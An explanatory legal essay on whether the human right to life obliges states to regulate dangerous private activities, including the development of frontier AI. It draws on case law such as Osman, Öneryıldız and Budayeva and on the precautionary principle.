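# The right to life and the duty of states to regulate dangerous technologies, including privately developed AI

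## What does the right to life ask of a state besides not killing?

The right to life bars governments from taking life arbitrarily, and all the main treaties on civil and political rights contain it. Its most familiar use is against governments that kill by execution without trial, by police gunfire or in secret detention. Courts and treaty bodies also read it as a duty to protect people from dangers created by others, such as armed gangs or negligent private hospitals. This duty makes the right to life relevant to debates about technologies that private companies build.

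Suppose a company is training an AI system, and some of its own engineers say the finished system could kill a great many people. The engineers may be wrong, and nobody has died. The government of the country where the company works has heard the warnings but has passed no law on the subject, so the training continues. The government has killed no one and neither owns nor directs the company, so if it has broken human rights law, it has done so by failing to act.

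Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some scholars, including Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate these companies. The literature is young, and Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, found no in-depth research on how AI and the right to life interact. No court or treaty body appears to have decided whether states have this duty.

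### The treaty texts

The treaty with the widest reach is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966), which has 175 states parties according to the encyclopedia entry of the same name. Article 6 begins by recognising that every human being has an inherent right to life, which "shall be protected by law", and forbids the arbitrary taking of life.

Three regional treaties also protect the right to life. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention, begins: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It then forbids intentional killing, with a closed list of exceptions, such as force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. Article 4 of the American Convention on Human Rights gives every person the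 right to have their life respected, requires that right to be "protected by law", and bans arbitrary deprivation of life. Article 4 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights declares human beings inviolable and contains the same ban, but lacks the phrase "protected by law".

Under Article 4 of the ICCPR, states may suspend some rights when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life, which Article 6 protects. The European Convention has the same rule, with an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. A government therefore could not set the right to life aside by declaring an emergency over a technological race with a rival. It might still argue that the emergency changes how much protection it can reasonably provide. The Human Rights Committee accepts in *General comment No. 36*, the main UN interpretation of Article 6, that an emergency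 can affect the scope of the protective measures a state must take.

### Negative and positive obligations

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into negative and positive obligations. A negative obligation is a duty not to violate a right. Under the right to life, the state must not take life arbitrarily, so police who shoot an unarmed demonstrator breach this obligation. A positive obligation is a duty to take steps to secure the right. Police may breach it if they ignore a credible plot to murder a witness, even if the murderer has no connection with the state.

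The government in the AI example has respected its negative obligation. Whether it has violated the right to life depends on whether it also has a positive obligation, and how far that obligation goes.

None of the four treaties uses the term "positive obligation". Lawyers find the duty in two places in the texts, and the first is the phrase "protected by law". The Human Rights Committee reads this phrase as requiring states to build a legal framework for the full enjoyment of the right to life, and to adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" against all reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private persons and entities. On a narrower reading, a criminal code that punishes homicide could be enough. Separate legal tests determine which threats are reasonably foreseeable. Because the Committee's reading covers private entities, a state cannot escape the duty in the AI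 example by objecting that a company's conduct is not its own.

The other textual basis is the general clause in which states promise to give effect to all the rights in a treaty. Under Article 2 of the ICCPR, each state undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights of individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is the link that must exist between a state and a person before the state owes that person anything under the treaty. The American Convention uses the same two verbs, and under Article 1 of the European Convention states "shall secure" the rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. "Ensure" would add nothing to "respect" if it meant only "refrain from violating", so it is most naturally read as requiring states to act.

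Where existing law does not give effect to a right, the ICCPR also requires the state to adopt "such laws or other measures as may be necessary" to do so. Under the same committee's earlier General Comment No. 31, reproduced in the Danish Institute for Human Rights' online guide, a state joining the treaty must change any domestic practices, as well as laws, that fall short of it. Article 1 of the African Charter contains a similar commitment to adopt legislative or other measures, which partly makes up for the phrase missing from Article 4.

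States' positive obligation to protect life is not seriously in doubt, but its scope is disputed. A duty to pass laws against foreseeable dangers is broad enough to cover almost anything that kills people, so interpreters have had to find ways to limit it.

### *Velásquez Rodríguez v Honduras*

The early judgment that did most to define this duty was the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' ruling of 29 July 1988 on the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a student in Honduras. On 12 September 1981, several heavily armed men in civilian clothes, driving a white Ford without licence plates, kidnapped him from a parking lot in downtown Tegucigalpa. Nobody saw him free again. The court found that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras in much the same way from 1981 to 1984. People acting for Velásquez brought three petitions of habeas corpus (a demand that the authorities produce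 a detainee before a judge) and two criminal complaints, but none succeeded. When the government finally offered an investigation, it assigned the armed forces, who were themselves accused, to carry it out.

The court concluded that agents acting under cover of public authority had carried out the kidnapping, which was enough to make Honduras responsible. The judges also explained when a state is responsible for harm it did not itself inflict. An illegal act by a private or unidentified person can make the state internationally responsible "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing it or responding to it. The court therefore found that even if nobody had proved that state agents took Velásquez, the authorities' failure to act would still have breached Honduras's duty to ensure his rights.

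The court presented the failure to act as enough by itself to make a state responsible, so this passage is relevant even if the case was really about state agents. The court also required states to take "reasonable steps to prevent situations that could result in the violation of that ...". They must use means of a "legal, political, administrative and cultural nature", and having suitable laws is not enough if the government does not act on them.

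The Honduran case is still very different from the AI example. Kidnapping was already a crime in Honduras, so the state needed its police, prosecutors and judges to enforce existing law, and the harm had already happened. In the AI example, the company's conduct is lawful, the harm lies in the future, and the state has not yet legislated. The judgment establishes that a state is not excused for failing to act just because a private party caused the harm, but it leaves open how much a state must do about a lawful business that might one day cause deaths.

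### Due diligence

The court relied on due diligence, a standard of conduct that requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but not to guarantee that it succeeds.

Suppose a private coach company runs buses over a mountain road. The transport ministry licenses the company, requires a brake test every year, and employs inspectors who can order an unsafe bus off the road. One night a bus's brakes fail and eleven passengers die. A mechanic had forged the latest test certificate well enough to fool a competent inspector. The company and the mechanic may face a court, but the state has probably met its duty. If the ministry had instead stopped inspecting buses years earlier and left drivers' letters about the brakes unanswered, the state would probably be in breach over the same crash, because it had ordinary means of prevention and did not use them.

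The Human Rights Committee says that states must provide adequate protection, "including continuous supervision", with respect to private entities such as transport companies and hospitals. But the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to take preventive measures.

The committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state. In the coach example, the ministry does not have to close every mountain road, although closing them would save lives. States also have some choice of method. The preamble to the European Convention recognises that they have a "margin of appreciation", the room that the European Court of Human Rights leaves a state to decide how to meet an obligation. One state might license coach companies, and another might rely on strict liability and compulsory insurance.

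According to the committee, a state may violate Article 6 through a reasonably foreseeable threat to life even if nobody dies. This part of the standard is less obvious but matters more for AI. In principle, someone could fault the government in the AI example today, before any disaster, if the threat is of the right kind and the government has done less than reasonable diligence requires. Both conditions are hard to establish for a technology whose dangers experts dispute. The coach example makes them look easier to establish than they are, because everyone knows that worn brakes are dangerous.

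### Who interprets the treaties, and with what force

It matters a good deal who said what, because the bodies that interpret these treaties do not all have the power to bind states.

The European Court of Human Rights can rule on any question about the meaning and application of the European Convention. Its final judgments bind the state that was party to the case. Other states are not formally bound, but they can expect the court to apply the same reasoning to them. The Inter-American Court has similar power over states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In *Velásquez Rodríguez*, it ordered Honduras to compensate the victim's next of kin and kept the case open so it could set the amount if the parties could not agree. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can issue binding judgments against states that have accepted its authority. The African Commission on Human and Peoples'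 Rights also interprets the African Charter, and its general comment on Article 4 covers many threats to life besides the death penalty. The commission describes the comment as a guide for states and civil society.

The Human Rights Committee, rather than a court, interprets the ICCPR. Its eighteen members are experts who are elected by the member states and serve in a personal capacity. The committee considers complaints from individuals, but only against states that have joined a separate instrument, the Optional Protocol. The Government of Canada (1980) described such complaints as resting on "optional provisions". The committee issues its conclusions on a complaint as "views", and it also writes general comments, which explain what an article of the treaty means for all parties. Lawyers treat both as authoritative and courts often cite them, but neither binds a state as a court judgment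 does.

Courts can also give advisory opinions, which answer a legal question outside any lawsuit. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gives them at the request of UN bodies. An advisory opinion is not itself binding, but it can influence binding judgments. In *Velásquez Rodríguez*, for instance, the judges drew on a 1986 advisory opinion from their own court to explain the duty to respect rights.

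The broadest statement of the duty, which covers all reasonably foreseeable threats from private entities, comes from a committee whose general comments are not legally binding. The *Velásquez Rodríguez* judgment did bind Honduras, but it concerned kidnappings. A lawyer arguing that states must regulate AI therefore has to cite the committee for the duty's scope and the courts for its legal force, and a government's lawyer will point out that the binding judgments are narrower. The European Court has partly closed this gap with binding judgments about hazardous industries.

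No interpreter has yet applied these duties directly to AI companies. Companies are not parties to the treaties, and although the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out an expectation that they respect human rights, that expectation is not in itself a legal duty. The only passage in *General comment No. 36* that comes close to the subject concerns autonomous weapons. In the Human Rights Committee's view, nobody should develop such weapons and put them into operation without first establishing that their use conforms with Article 6. This rule is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But the paragraph is about states that develop or buy weapons, and applying the rule to a private company with a general-purpose model would require a further argument.

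### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

People who warn about advanced AI often speak of existential risk. Druzin and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development.

The right to life covers the first half of that definition, extinction, more clearly than the second, a permanent loss of potential. A catastrophe that caused extinction would kill everyone alive, so the threat of one is also a threat to the life of each person a state must protect. A permanent loss of potential might involve few deaths or none, for example if people lived out their natural lives under a system they could never change or escape. That could be terrible, and it might violate other rights. But Article 6 protects individuals from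 unnatural or premature death and entitles them to a life with dignity, and it is hard to read it as also giving humanity a right to fulfil its long-term potential.

Most of the disasters that worry governments are smaller than extinction. An AI system might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or might disable a power grid in winter, and thousands of people could die while humanity and its courts survived. The Human Rights Committee has already addressed similar dangers, though its general comment on the right to life does not deal with human extinction as such. The Committee tells states to develop, when necessary, contingency plans for disasters that include "radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". It also says that they must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state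 actors.

Survivors of a mass-casualty event can sue, and the state can pay them, but extinction would leave nobody to bring or hear a claim. A duty to prevent extinction is therefore worth something only if a court or legislature will act on it beforehand. The chance of extinction is also hard to estimate, because investigators can study past pandemics, blackouts and industrial accidents but have no record of past human extinctions. Still, the number of lives at stake gives a reason to demand more of states as the possible harm grows, even when its probability is unclear. Druzin and colleagues base their case on this reasoning and apply it to extinction in particular. A state that rejects their argument would still owe its population protection against threats such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network.

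## When does the duty to protect life arise, and what does it demand?

Courts and treaty bodies limit the duty to protect life by specifying when it arises and how much it demands. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes two duties. Under the operational duty, the authorities must take specific protective steps once they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life. Under the framework duty, a state must have laws, licensing and supervision for activities that endanger the public, even if nobody has reported a particular danger. The Human Rights Committee uses a broader test, under which the duty arises once a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable.

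### The operational duty: *Osman v. the United Kingdom*

*Osman v. the United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1998, concerned the danger posed by a London schoolteacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, who had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He gave the boy money and presents, followed him and a friend home, and in April 1987 changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and someone stole their files from the school office. The headmaster met the police five times between March and May 1987. A psychiatrist who examined Paget-Lewis three times reported personality problems but no mental illness. The education authority suspended and reprimanded him, then let him teach at other schools.

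During the rest of that year somebody threw a brick through the Osmans' window, smashed the windscreen of the family car and jammed their front door lock with superglue. In December, Paget-Lewis's car hit a van in which Ahmet's friend was a passenger. The driver recalled Paget-Lewis saying he was not worried, because in a few months he would be "doing life". Ten days after the collision the police went to arrest him for criminal damage and found nobody at home. On 7 March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet, then drove to the deputy headmaster's house, where he wounded the deputy and killed his son. When the police arrested him, he asked why they had not stopped him after all the warning signs.

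Ahmet and his mother argued that the police had failed to protect the family's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 2 can require the authorities to protect a person from someone else's crimes, and set out what an applicant must prove.

The duty arises only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, about the risk at the time. Police therefore cannot escape it by leaving reports unread, but judges should not treat them as having known what became obvious only after the killing. The British government argued that a failure should count as a breach only if it amounted to gross dereliction or wilful disregard of the duty to protect life. The court rejected this standard as too rigid to give people practical and effective protection.

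The risk must also be "real and immediate" and threaten the life of an identified individual or individuals. The court did not define "immediate" in *Osman*, and later cases have interpreted the word surprisingly broadly.

Finally, a breach requires that the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, "might have been expected to avoid that risk". The duty does not require the police to break the law, and the court stressed that they must respect the rights of suspects as well as those of potential victims. Nor must the duty impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden", because people are unpredictable and the police often have to choose between priorities.

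The case summary *Osman v. United Kingdom* records that the judges found, by seventeen votes to three, no violation of Article 2 by the United Kingdom. They found no decisive stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the Osmans' lives were in danger. None of the vandalism was life-threatening, and no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to it. His more ominous remarks seemed to be about the deputy headmaster, if anyone. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect police officers to judge him dangerous when a psychiatrist had not.

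The applicants had listed several missed opportunities, such as searching the teacher's home or having him detained under mental health law. The court answered that nobody could say these steps "would in fact" have removed the threat. That is a stricter standard than the test's phrase "might have been expected", which requires only a reasonable prospect of success. But the European Court of Human Rights did find a violation of the family's right of access to a court, because an English court had struck out their negligence claim on the ground that the police were immune from such suits.

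*Osman* involved a known family, a known suspect and a year of warnings, but the Article 2 claim still failed. Anyone who relies only on the operational duty is therefore in a weak position when the source and victims of a danger are less clear.

### The framework duty: *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*

Claimants usually do better when the danger comes from a hazardous activity that the state could have regulated. The leading example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), about a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. The tip covered about 35 hectares of a slope above a valley. When four districts began using it in the early 1970s, the nearest built-up area was 3.5 kilometres away. People later built houses around it without permission, some about fifty metres from the refuse.

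In April 1991 the district council asked a local court to appoint experts to inspect the site. Their report of 7 May 1991 described many health risks and the danger of a methane explosion. Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when mixed with air in certain proportions, and the tip had no system to collect or burn the gas. The experts wrote, "May God preserve us, as the damage could be very substantial".

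On 27 May the report reached the four councils that used the tip. Three councils, including the city council, applied to have it set aside, then let their applications lapse. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to bring the site up to standard. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily, but the city council opposed him. The council was planning new waste sites, due to be finished during 1993.

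On the morning of 28 April 1993, the methane exploded. Refuse slid down the hill and buried about ten houses, killing thirty-nine people. Nine of them were close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who had built his house there in 1988. Three engineering professors later assigned a quarter of the responsibility each to the city council, the district council and the slum's inhabitants, and an eighth each to the environment ministry and the national government, which had encouraged illegal building through repeated amnesties.

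The European Court of Human Rights has held that the duty to protect life under Article 2 covers every activity that could endanger people's lives, "whether public or not". The duty applies with even more force to industrial activities, which are dangerous by their nature. The court held this despite Turkey's warning that, on so broad a reading, simply living near an airport or a nuclear power station could give rise to a violation. How likely the harm was, who caused it and whether they did so deliberately are relevant to whether the state broke its duty, but not to whether the duty exists.

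The phrase "whether public or not" helps the argument for extending the duty to private companies. However, public authorities ran this tip, so the judges did not have to rule on a private operator. They also treated the authorities' role in setting up the site and authorising its operation as an aggravating factor. A government defending its oversight of private industry could fairly cite both facts. But the duty exists because the activity can kill people, whoever owns the site.

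The court then described what a state must have in place. Its regulations must fit the special features of the activity, particularly the level of risk to human life. Before and after an accident, the state must provide:

- rules on the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity
- a legal requirement that everyone concerned take practical measures to protect the people whom the activity might endanger
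- public access to information about the danger
- procedures for identifying technical shortcomings, as well as errors by the people responsible at different levels
- an independent and impartial official inquiry when people have died, which the authorities must open on their own initiative and which can lead to criminal penalties where its findings justify them

Turkey already had many of the necessary rules. Regulations of March 1991 banned new rubbish tips within 1,000 metres of housing and required drainage pipes for gas. The European Court of Human Rights still found the framework defective, because the authorities had opened and operated the site in breach of technical standards and because there was no coherent system of supervision to push the responsible bodies to act or work together. A state can therefore breach the framework duty even if its law is adequate on paper, and having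 no law at all would presumably be a clearer breach.

The Turkish government also argued that it could not clear whole neighbourhoods and move a huge waste site overnight. The judges said that it was not their task to choose the best policy for Istanbul's slums, and that states have a wide margin of appreciation in difficult social and technical matters. But that margin did not excuse Turkey for leaving a known hazard alone, because the authorities could have installed a gas-extraction system in time. The system would have been effective and affordable, and Turkey's own regulations required one.

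The government also failed in its attempt to blame the residents, who had built illegally. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the authorities had let them live there undisturbed, charged them council tax and supplied them with public services. The government had not shown that anyone told the residents about the methane. The court added that even a warning would not have absolved the state unless it had also taken more practical measures.

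*Öneryıldız* also applied the operational duty. The judges found that authorities at several levels knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to "a number of persons living near" the tip. This test is looser than the one in *Osman*, where the duty concerned identified individuals. Officials in 1991 could have used a map to find the houses in the path of the waste, but they could not have known which thirty-nine people would die.

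The official response to the accident led to a separate violation. Police, prosecutors and inspectors had worked quickly, but an Istanbul court convicted two mayors only of negligence in their public duties, which left open whether they were responsible for the deaths. It gave them suspended fines worth about €9.70. For most unintentional deaths, the European Court of Human Rights accepts civil or even disciplinary remedies. But where officials fully understood the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and failed to use their powers, the absence of any criminal charge or prosecution may violate Article 2, although the victims have no right to a conviction.

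### Natural hazards and the margin of appreciation

The duty to protect life covers natural hazards as well as threats from people or their activities, such as the gunman in *Osman* and the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız*. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's case entry, two rivers prone to mudslides run through Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus. In August 1999, a mud and debris flow seriously damaged the dam there. The European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) that ten days later, the director of a state institute that monitored mountain hazards wrote to the regional president. He asked for emergency repairs to the dam and an early-warning system.

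Mudslides hit a Russian town between 18 and 25 July 2000, killing Mr Budayev and others and destroying the applicants' homes. The authorities had neither repaired the dam nor set up the warning system. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as Housing Rights Watch's *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* reports.

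In an overview of its work in 2008, the European Court of Human Rights highlighted the distinction *Budayeva* drew between natural disasters and the regulation of dangerous activities. States have a wider margin of appreciation when they respond to a natural event beyond human control, because a ministry can refuse a chemical works a licence or order it to close, but can only forecast a mudslide, build against it and move people out of the way. It must also divide limited money between this danger and many others. Russia still lost, despite what the digest *Budayeva and Others v Russia* describes as a "broad margin of appreciation". Its own specialists had told the authorities what to do eleven months before the disaster, much as the experts in Istanbul had.

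Some disasters have both natural and human causes. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), six people complained about a flood in Vladivostok on 7 August 2001. UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012) explains that, after very heavy rain, a reservoir's managers released water because they feared it might collapse. Obstructions filled the river channel below. According to the judgment, the head of the state-owned water company had warned the city administration in a June 1999 letter that rubbish, small trees and bushes had blocked the channel, with potentially grave consequences.

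Rain did not fully excuse Russia for the flood in *Kolyadenko*, because the reservoir was a man-made installation under public management. The European Court of Human Rights therefore applied the framework duty in almost the same words as in *Öneryıldız*. It found that Russia had violated Article 2 in respect of some of the applicants, although they had survived, because the complaint was that the state had put lives at risk, which did not require a death. But a flood had actually occurred, so *Kolyadenko* does not go as far as finding a state in violation for a danger that has never materialised.

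States have less discretion in regulating man-made hazards, such as dangerous technologies, than in responding to natural ones, such as bad weather. Their discretion in technical fields is still wide, and a government can defend an unusual regulatory system if it works.

### What a state ought to know, and whom it must protect

Most of these cases depended on warnings the authorities had received directly. Stoyanova's *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* examines how the European Court of Human Rights deals with such knowledge, because the court has consistently tied positive obligations to what the authorities knew or ought to have known. The words "ought to have known" matter most when no official report exists or the government denies having understood one.

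*Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) shows that a court can expect a government to keep up with scientific and medical opinion about a danger. The applicants were former workers at a state-owned ship-repair yard and the relatives of a worker who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The men had worked with asbestos for decades. Based on the opinion available at the time, the court concluded that the Maltese government had known or ought to have known of the danger since at least the early 1970s. Maltese law did not adequately protect workers until many years later. The court found a violation of Article 2 in the case of the man who had died. It considered the surviving workers' complaints under Article 8, which protects private life, because their illnesses were not life-threatening in the same way.

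After *Brincat*, a government cannot defend itself merely by saying that nobody had written to warn it. It has to keep up with published research on the hazards that people under its protection face. But the medical evidence against asbestos was strong and had been building for decades. The court did not say how early in a scientific field's development a state has to start paying attention.

*Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002) concerned another element of the operational duty, the identified victim. In 1989 bank robbers fleeing through a town near Milan murdered a young man whose car they wanted. The robbers included men serving sentences for violent crimes who were on prison leave or day release. Nobody could have known in advance whom they would meet. The court accepted that Italy had a duty to protect society at large from such prisoners, so the victim's father did not have to show that his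 son had faced a special danger.

Italy nevertheless won. The judges who allowed the men out had no reason to expect them to threaten anyone's life, and the court did not object to the general policy of preparing prisoners for release. The duty extended to the wider public because the men were in the state's custody and the state had let them out. *Mastromatteo* therefore supports a duty towards the general public most strongly where the authorities control the source of the danger. It gives less support to a claim that the police must protect everyone from every potential criminal.

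The European Court of Human Rights has applied the word "immediate" broadly. In *Öneryıldız*, Turkey complained that the lower chamber, which first heard the case, never tested whether the danger was real and immediate. The Grand Chamber replied that neither point was in dispute. The risk of an explosion had existed long before the experts described it, and it could only have grown while the site carried on as before. "Immediate" is better read here as "already present", since it cannot have meant "about to happen" when nearly two years passed between the experts' report and the explosion.

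This reading helps claimants who cannot predict when a disaster will happen. In Ümraniye, methane was already collecting near people's homes while the councils argued, so only the date of the explosion was unknown. But a hazard that does not yet exist, and would arise only if an unfinished technology developed in a certain way, is harder to call immediate even in this relaxed sense. Specialists also understood how the harm would occur in *Öneryıldız*, *Budayeva* and *Kolyadenko*. Danger that science cannot yet quantify raises separate problems, which the court addressed in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025).

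### The reasonably foreseeable threat

Under the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, a state must act against a reasonably foreseeable threat to life even if the risk is not immediate and no victim has been identified. The committee defines a deprivation of life as intentional or "otherwise foreseeable and preventable" harm that ends a life, whether caused by an act or an omission.

Suppose a private company stores explosive fertiliser in a warehouse beside a housing estate. No law limits how much it may store, no inspector visits, and nothing has caught fire yet. The residents would struggle to win a case in the European Court of Human Rights, because it has mostly applied these duties after a disaster. Under the committee's test, which does not require a death, they could argue that the state is already in breach, since such explosions have happened before and ordinary regulation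 makes them less likely.

The Human Rights Committee does not give a probability at which a threat becomes "reasonably foreseeable". On a generous reading, a threat counts once informed people can describe how it might kill somebody. A stricter reading would require enough evidence for a competent authority to treat the threat as a real possibility. The stricter reading seems better, because the generous one would make the word "reasonably" redundant. The stricter reading also fits the general comment's examples of threats from private persons and entities, which include criminals, armed groups, transport companies, hospitals and security firms. All of these have killed people in ways that officials can study.

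The strength of the duty also varies within the document. States "must" adopt special measures, such as round-the-clock police protection, for people under a specific threat, which resembles the operational duty in *Osman*. The committee says that states "should" address general conditions in society that may give rise to direct threats to life, including gun violence, pervasive traffic and industrial accidents, environmental degradation, and diseases such as malaria. Here too, the threat need not come from a human being. The word "should" leaves states more room to argue about priorities. Traffic deaths are foreseeable, but that cannot mean that every state where they occur has violated the right to life.

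The Human Rights Committee comes close to the European framework duty in one passage, where it requires procedures for regulating activity that may cause death to have a basis in law and effective institutional safeguards. Its example is the protocols for administering new drugs. Drug testing is a useful comparison for other new technologies because the committee expects rules to be in place before patients take a drug, when nobody yet knows whether it will prove lethal.

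Cost can affect how much the committee expects of a state. A state may not cite a lack of resources as an excuse when prisoners die without needed care, because it assumes responsibility for the lives of people it detains. In other settings, a state can argue that a measure costs too much for the protection it offers, because the duty must not impose disproportionate burdens.

The table sets the tests side by side. In practice they overlap, and the facts of *Öneryıldız* would probably satisfy all of them.

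| Test | Trigger | Who is protected | What the state owes | How strictly the body reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational duty (*Osman*) | The authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to life | Identified individuals; in later cases, people living near a hazard, or the public when the state releases dangerous prisoners | Specific measures within its powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk | On the facts known at the time; the applicant need not show gross negligence, but the burden on the authorities must not be impossible or disproportionate |
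| Framework duty (*Öneryıldız*) | An activity, public or private, that may endanger life; natural hazards can give rise to similar duties | Anyone whom the activity might endanger | Licensing, safety rules, supervision, public information, and an effective inquiry after deaths | The court checks both the rules and their application; the margin over means is wide, and wider still for natural hazards |
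| Reasonably foreseeable threat (Human Rights Committee) | A threat or life-threatening situation that a state could reasonably foresee, even if nobody has died | Everyone to whom the state owes duties under the treaty, with special measures for people at particular risk | Appropriate laws and other reasonable protective measures | Due diligence without disproportionate burdens; the committee's conclusions are authoritative but not binding |

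## Does the duty cover a danger whose probability is unknown?

In the European cases about the rubbish tip, the reservoir and asbestos, specialists already understood how the hazard could kill. Experts on advanced AI disagree about whether the gravest danger exists at all. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must act anyway. They rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

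1. Advanced AI may pose an existential risk.
2. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but generally agree that the probability is above zero.
3. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment.
4. Human rights bodies have read precaution into the right to life.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk, whether a public body or a private company does the work.

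Premises 1 and 2 are factual. Even if both are true, the conclusion depends on the legal claims in premises 3 and 4, and it does not quite follow from them as stated. A principle that merely allows states to take precautions would not show that they must, and a human rights rule made for pollution might not cover software.

Druzin and colleagues invoke human rights for a practical reason. A claimant who relied on precaution alone would struggle to find an international tribunal that could hear a case about AI, whereas several courts and committees already receive complaints about the right to life. Premise 4 is also the more important of the two legal premises, because if human rights bodies have made precaution part of the right to life, it matters less whether the precautionary principle binds states outside human rights law.

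### Three readings of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on environment and development. InforMEA's *Giacomelli v. Italy*, an entry in an environmental law database, quotes it. States must apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

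Taken literally, the principle means that a government can no longer justify inaction by saying it is waiting for proof, though it can still argue that a measure costs too much or that other dangers are more urgent. Druzin and colleagues point to the mandatory "shall" in the text, but they accept that the principle's exact meaning and the obligations it places on states remain unclear.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new weedkiller. Two laboratories find signs that it damages the liver, and three others find nothing. If precaution only permits action, the government may ban the weedkiller and can defend the ban if an exporting country complains. If precaution requires action, the government breaks the law by ignoring the two worrying studies. On the most demanding reading, precaution shifts the burden of proof, and the government must keep the weedkiller off the market until the company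 shows that it is safe.

The clearest support for the permissive reading comes from trade law. In a 2001 case about asbestos products, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) allowed governments to rely in good faith on a scientific opinion that was "divergent, but qualified and respected". The Court of Justice of the European Union has also accepted restrictions on products when the studies were insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. Druzin and colleagues collect these rulings, which a government could cite if it restricted an AI product and faced a trade complaint. But the rulings don't support a complaint that a government has failed to restrict a product, and premise 5 is a claim of that kind.

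The best authority for requiring states to act when a danger's probability is unknown is a 2011 advisory opinion on deep seabed mining, which contractors carry out under state sponsorship. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that sponsoring states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage from their contractors' activities. It treated precaution as part of this duty of due diligence, which it applied even where scientific evidence was insufficient, provided there were "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber considered that a state would fail to meet its obligation if it disregarded such indications.

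That comes close to supporting the argument about AI, since the contractor may be a private company and due diligence is also the standard for protecting life. But a sponsoring state has vouched for its contractor under the treaty rules that govern the seabed, whereas a government has no comparable tie to an AI company that only operates on its territory.

European Union law also contains a duty to act. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice expected the authorities to act once they became aware of "serious scientific information" alleging a potential health risk from a relatively new product. The court drew on the EU treaties, which require a high level of health protection. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what precaution can mean in a legal system committed to it, but weaker evidence of what every state owes under international law.

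The burden-shifting reading has some support in older environmental texts. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) provides that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this would not endanger health. Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice defended the idea in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear testing, reasoning that whoever creates a danger may hold most of the information about it.

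Weeramantry's point fits AI companies well, because they can run tests on unreleased models that outsiders cannot. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states should not authorise AI products until developers fully understand the potential harm, but concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but did not accept that the approach reversed the burden of proof.

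*Pulp Mills* concerned the burden of proof before a court, not what a company must prove to a licensing agency. Medicines regulators already require manufacturers to provide evidence of safety, and nothing in the judgment prevents a state from requiring the same of AI developers. But the judgment does count against the claim that international law obliges every state to do so.

### Is precaution a general principle of international law?

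The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the first binding treaty on AI risks, but according to Druzin and colleagues it does not specifically address existential risk. Premise 3 therefore depends on a rule that binds states without a treaty. Such rules can come from custom, a general practice that states accept as legally required. International lawyers also recognise "general principles", a looser category that includes principles common to national legal systems.

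The law of the sea again provides the strongest support. In its 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber observed "a trend towards" making the precautionary approach part of customary law. The full tribunal went further in its 2024 opinion on climate change and the pollution of the sea by greenhouse gases. It advised that states do not need scientific certainty to decide which measures are necessary, and that they "must apply the precautionary approach". It considered this approach all the more necessary because of the risk of serious and irreversible damage.

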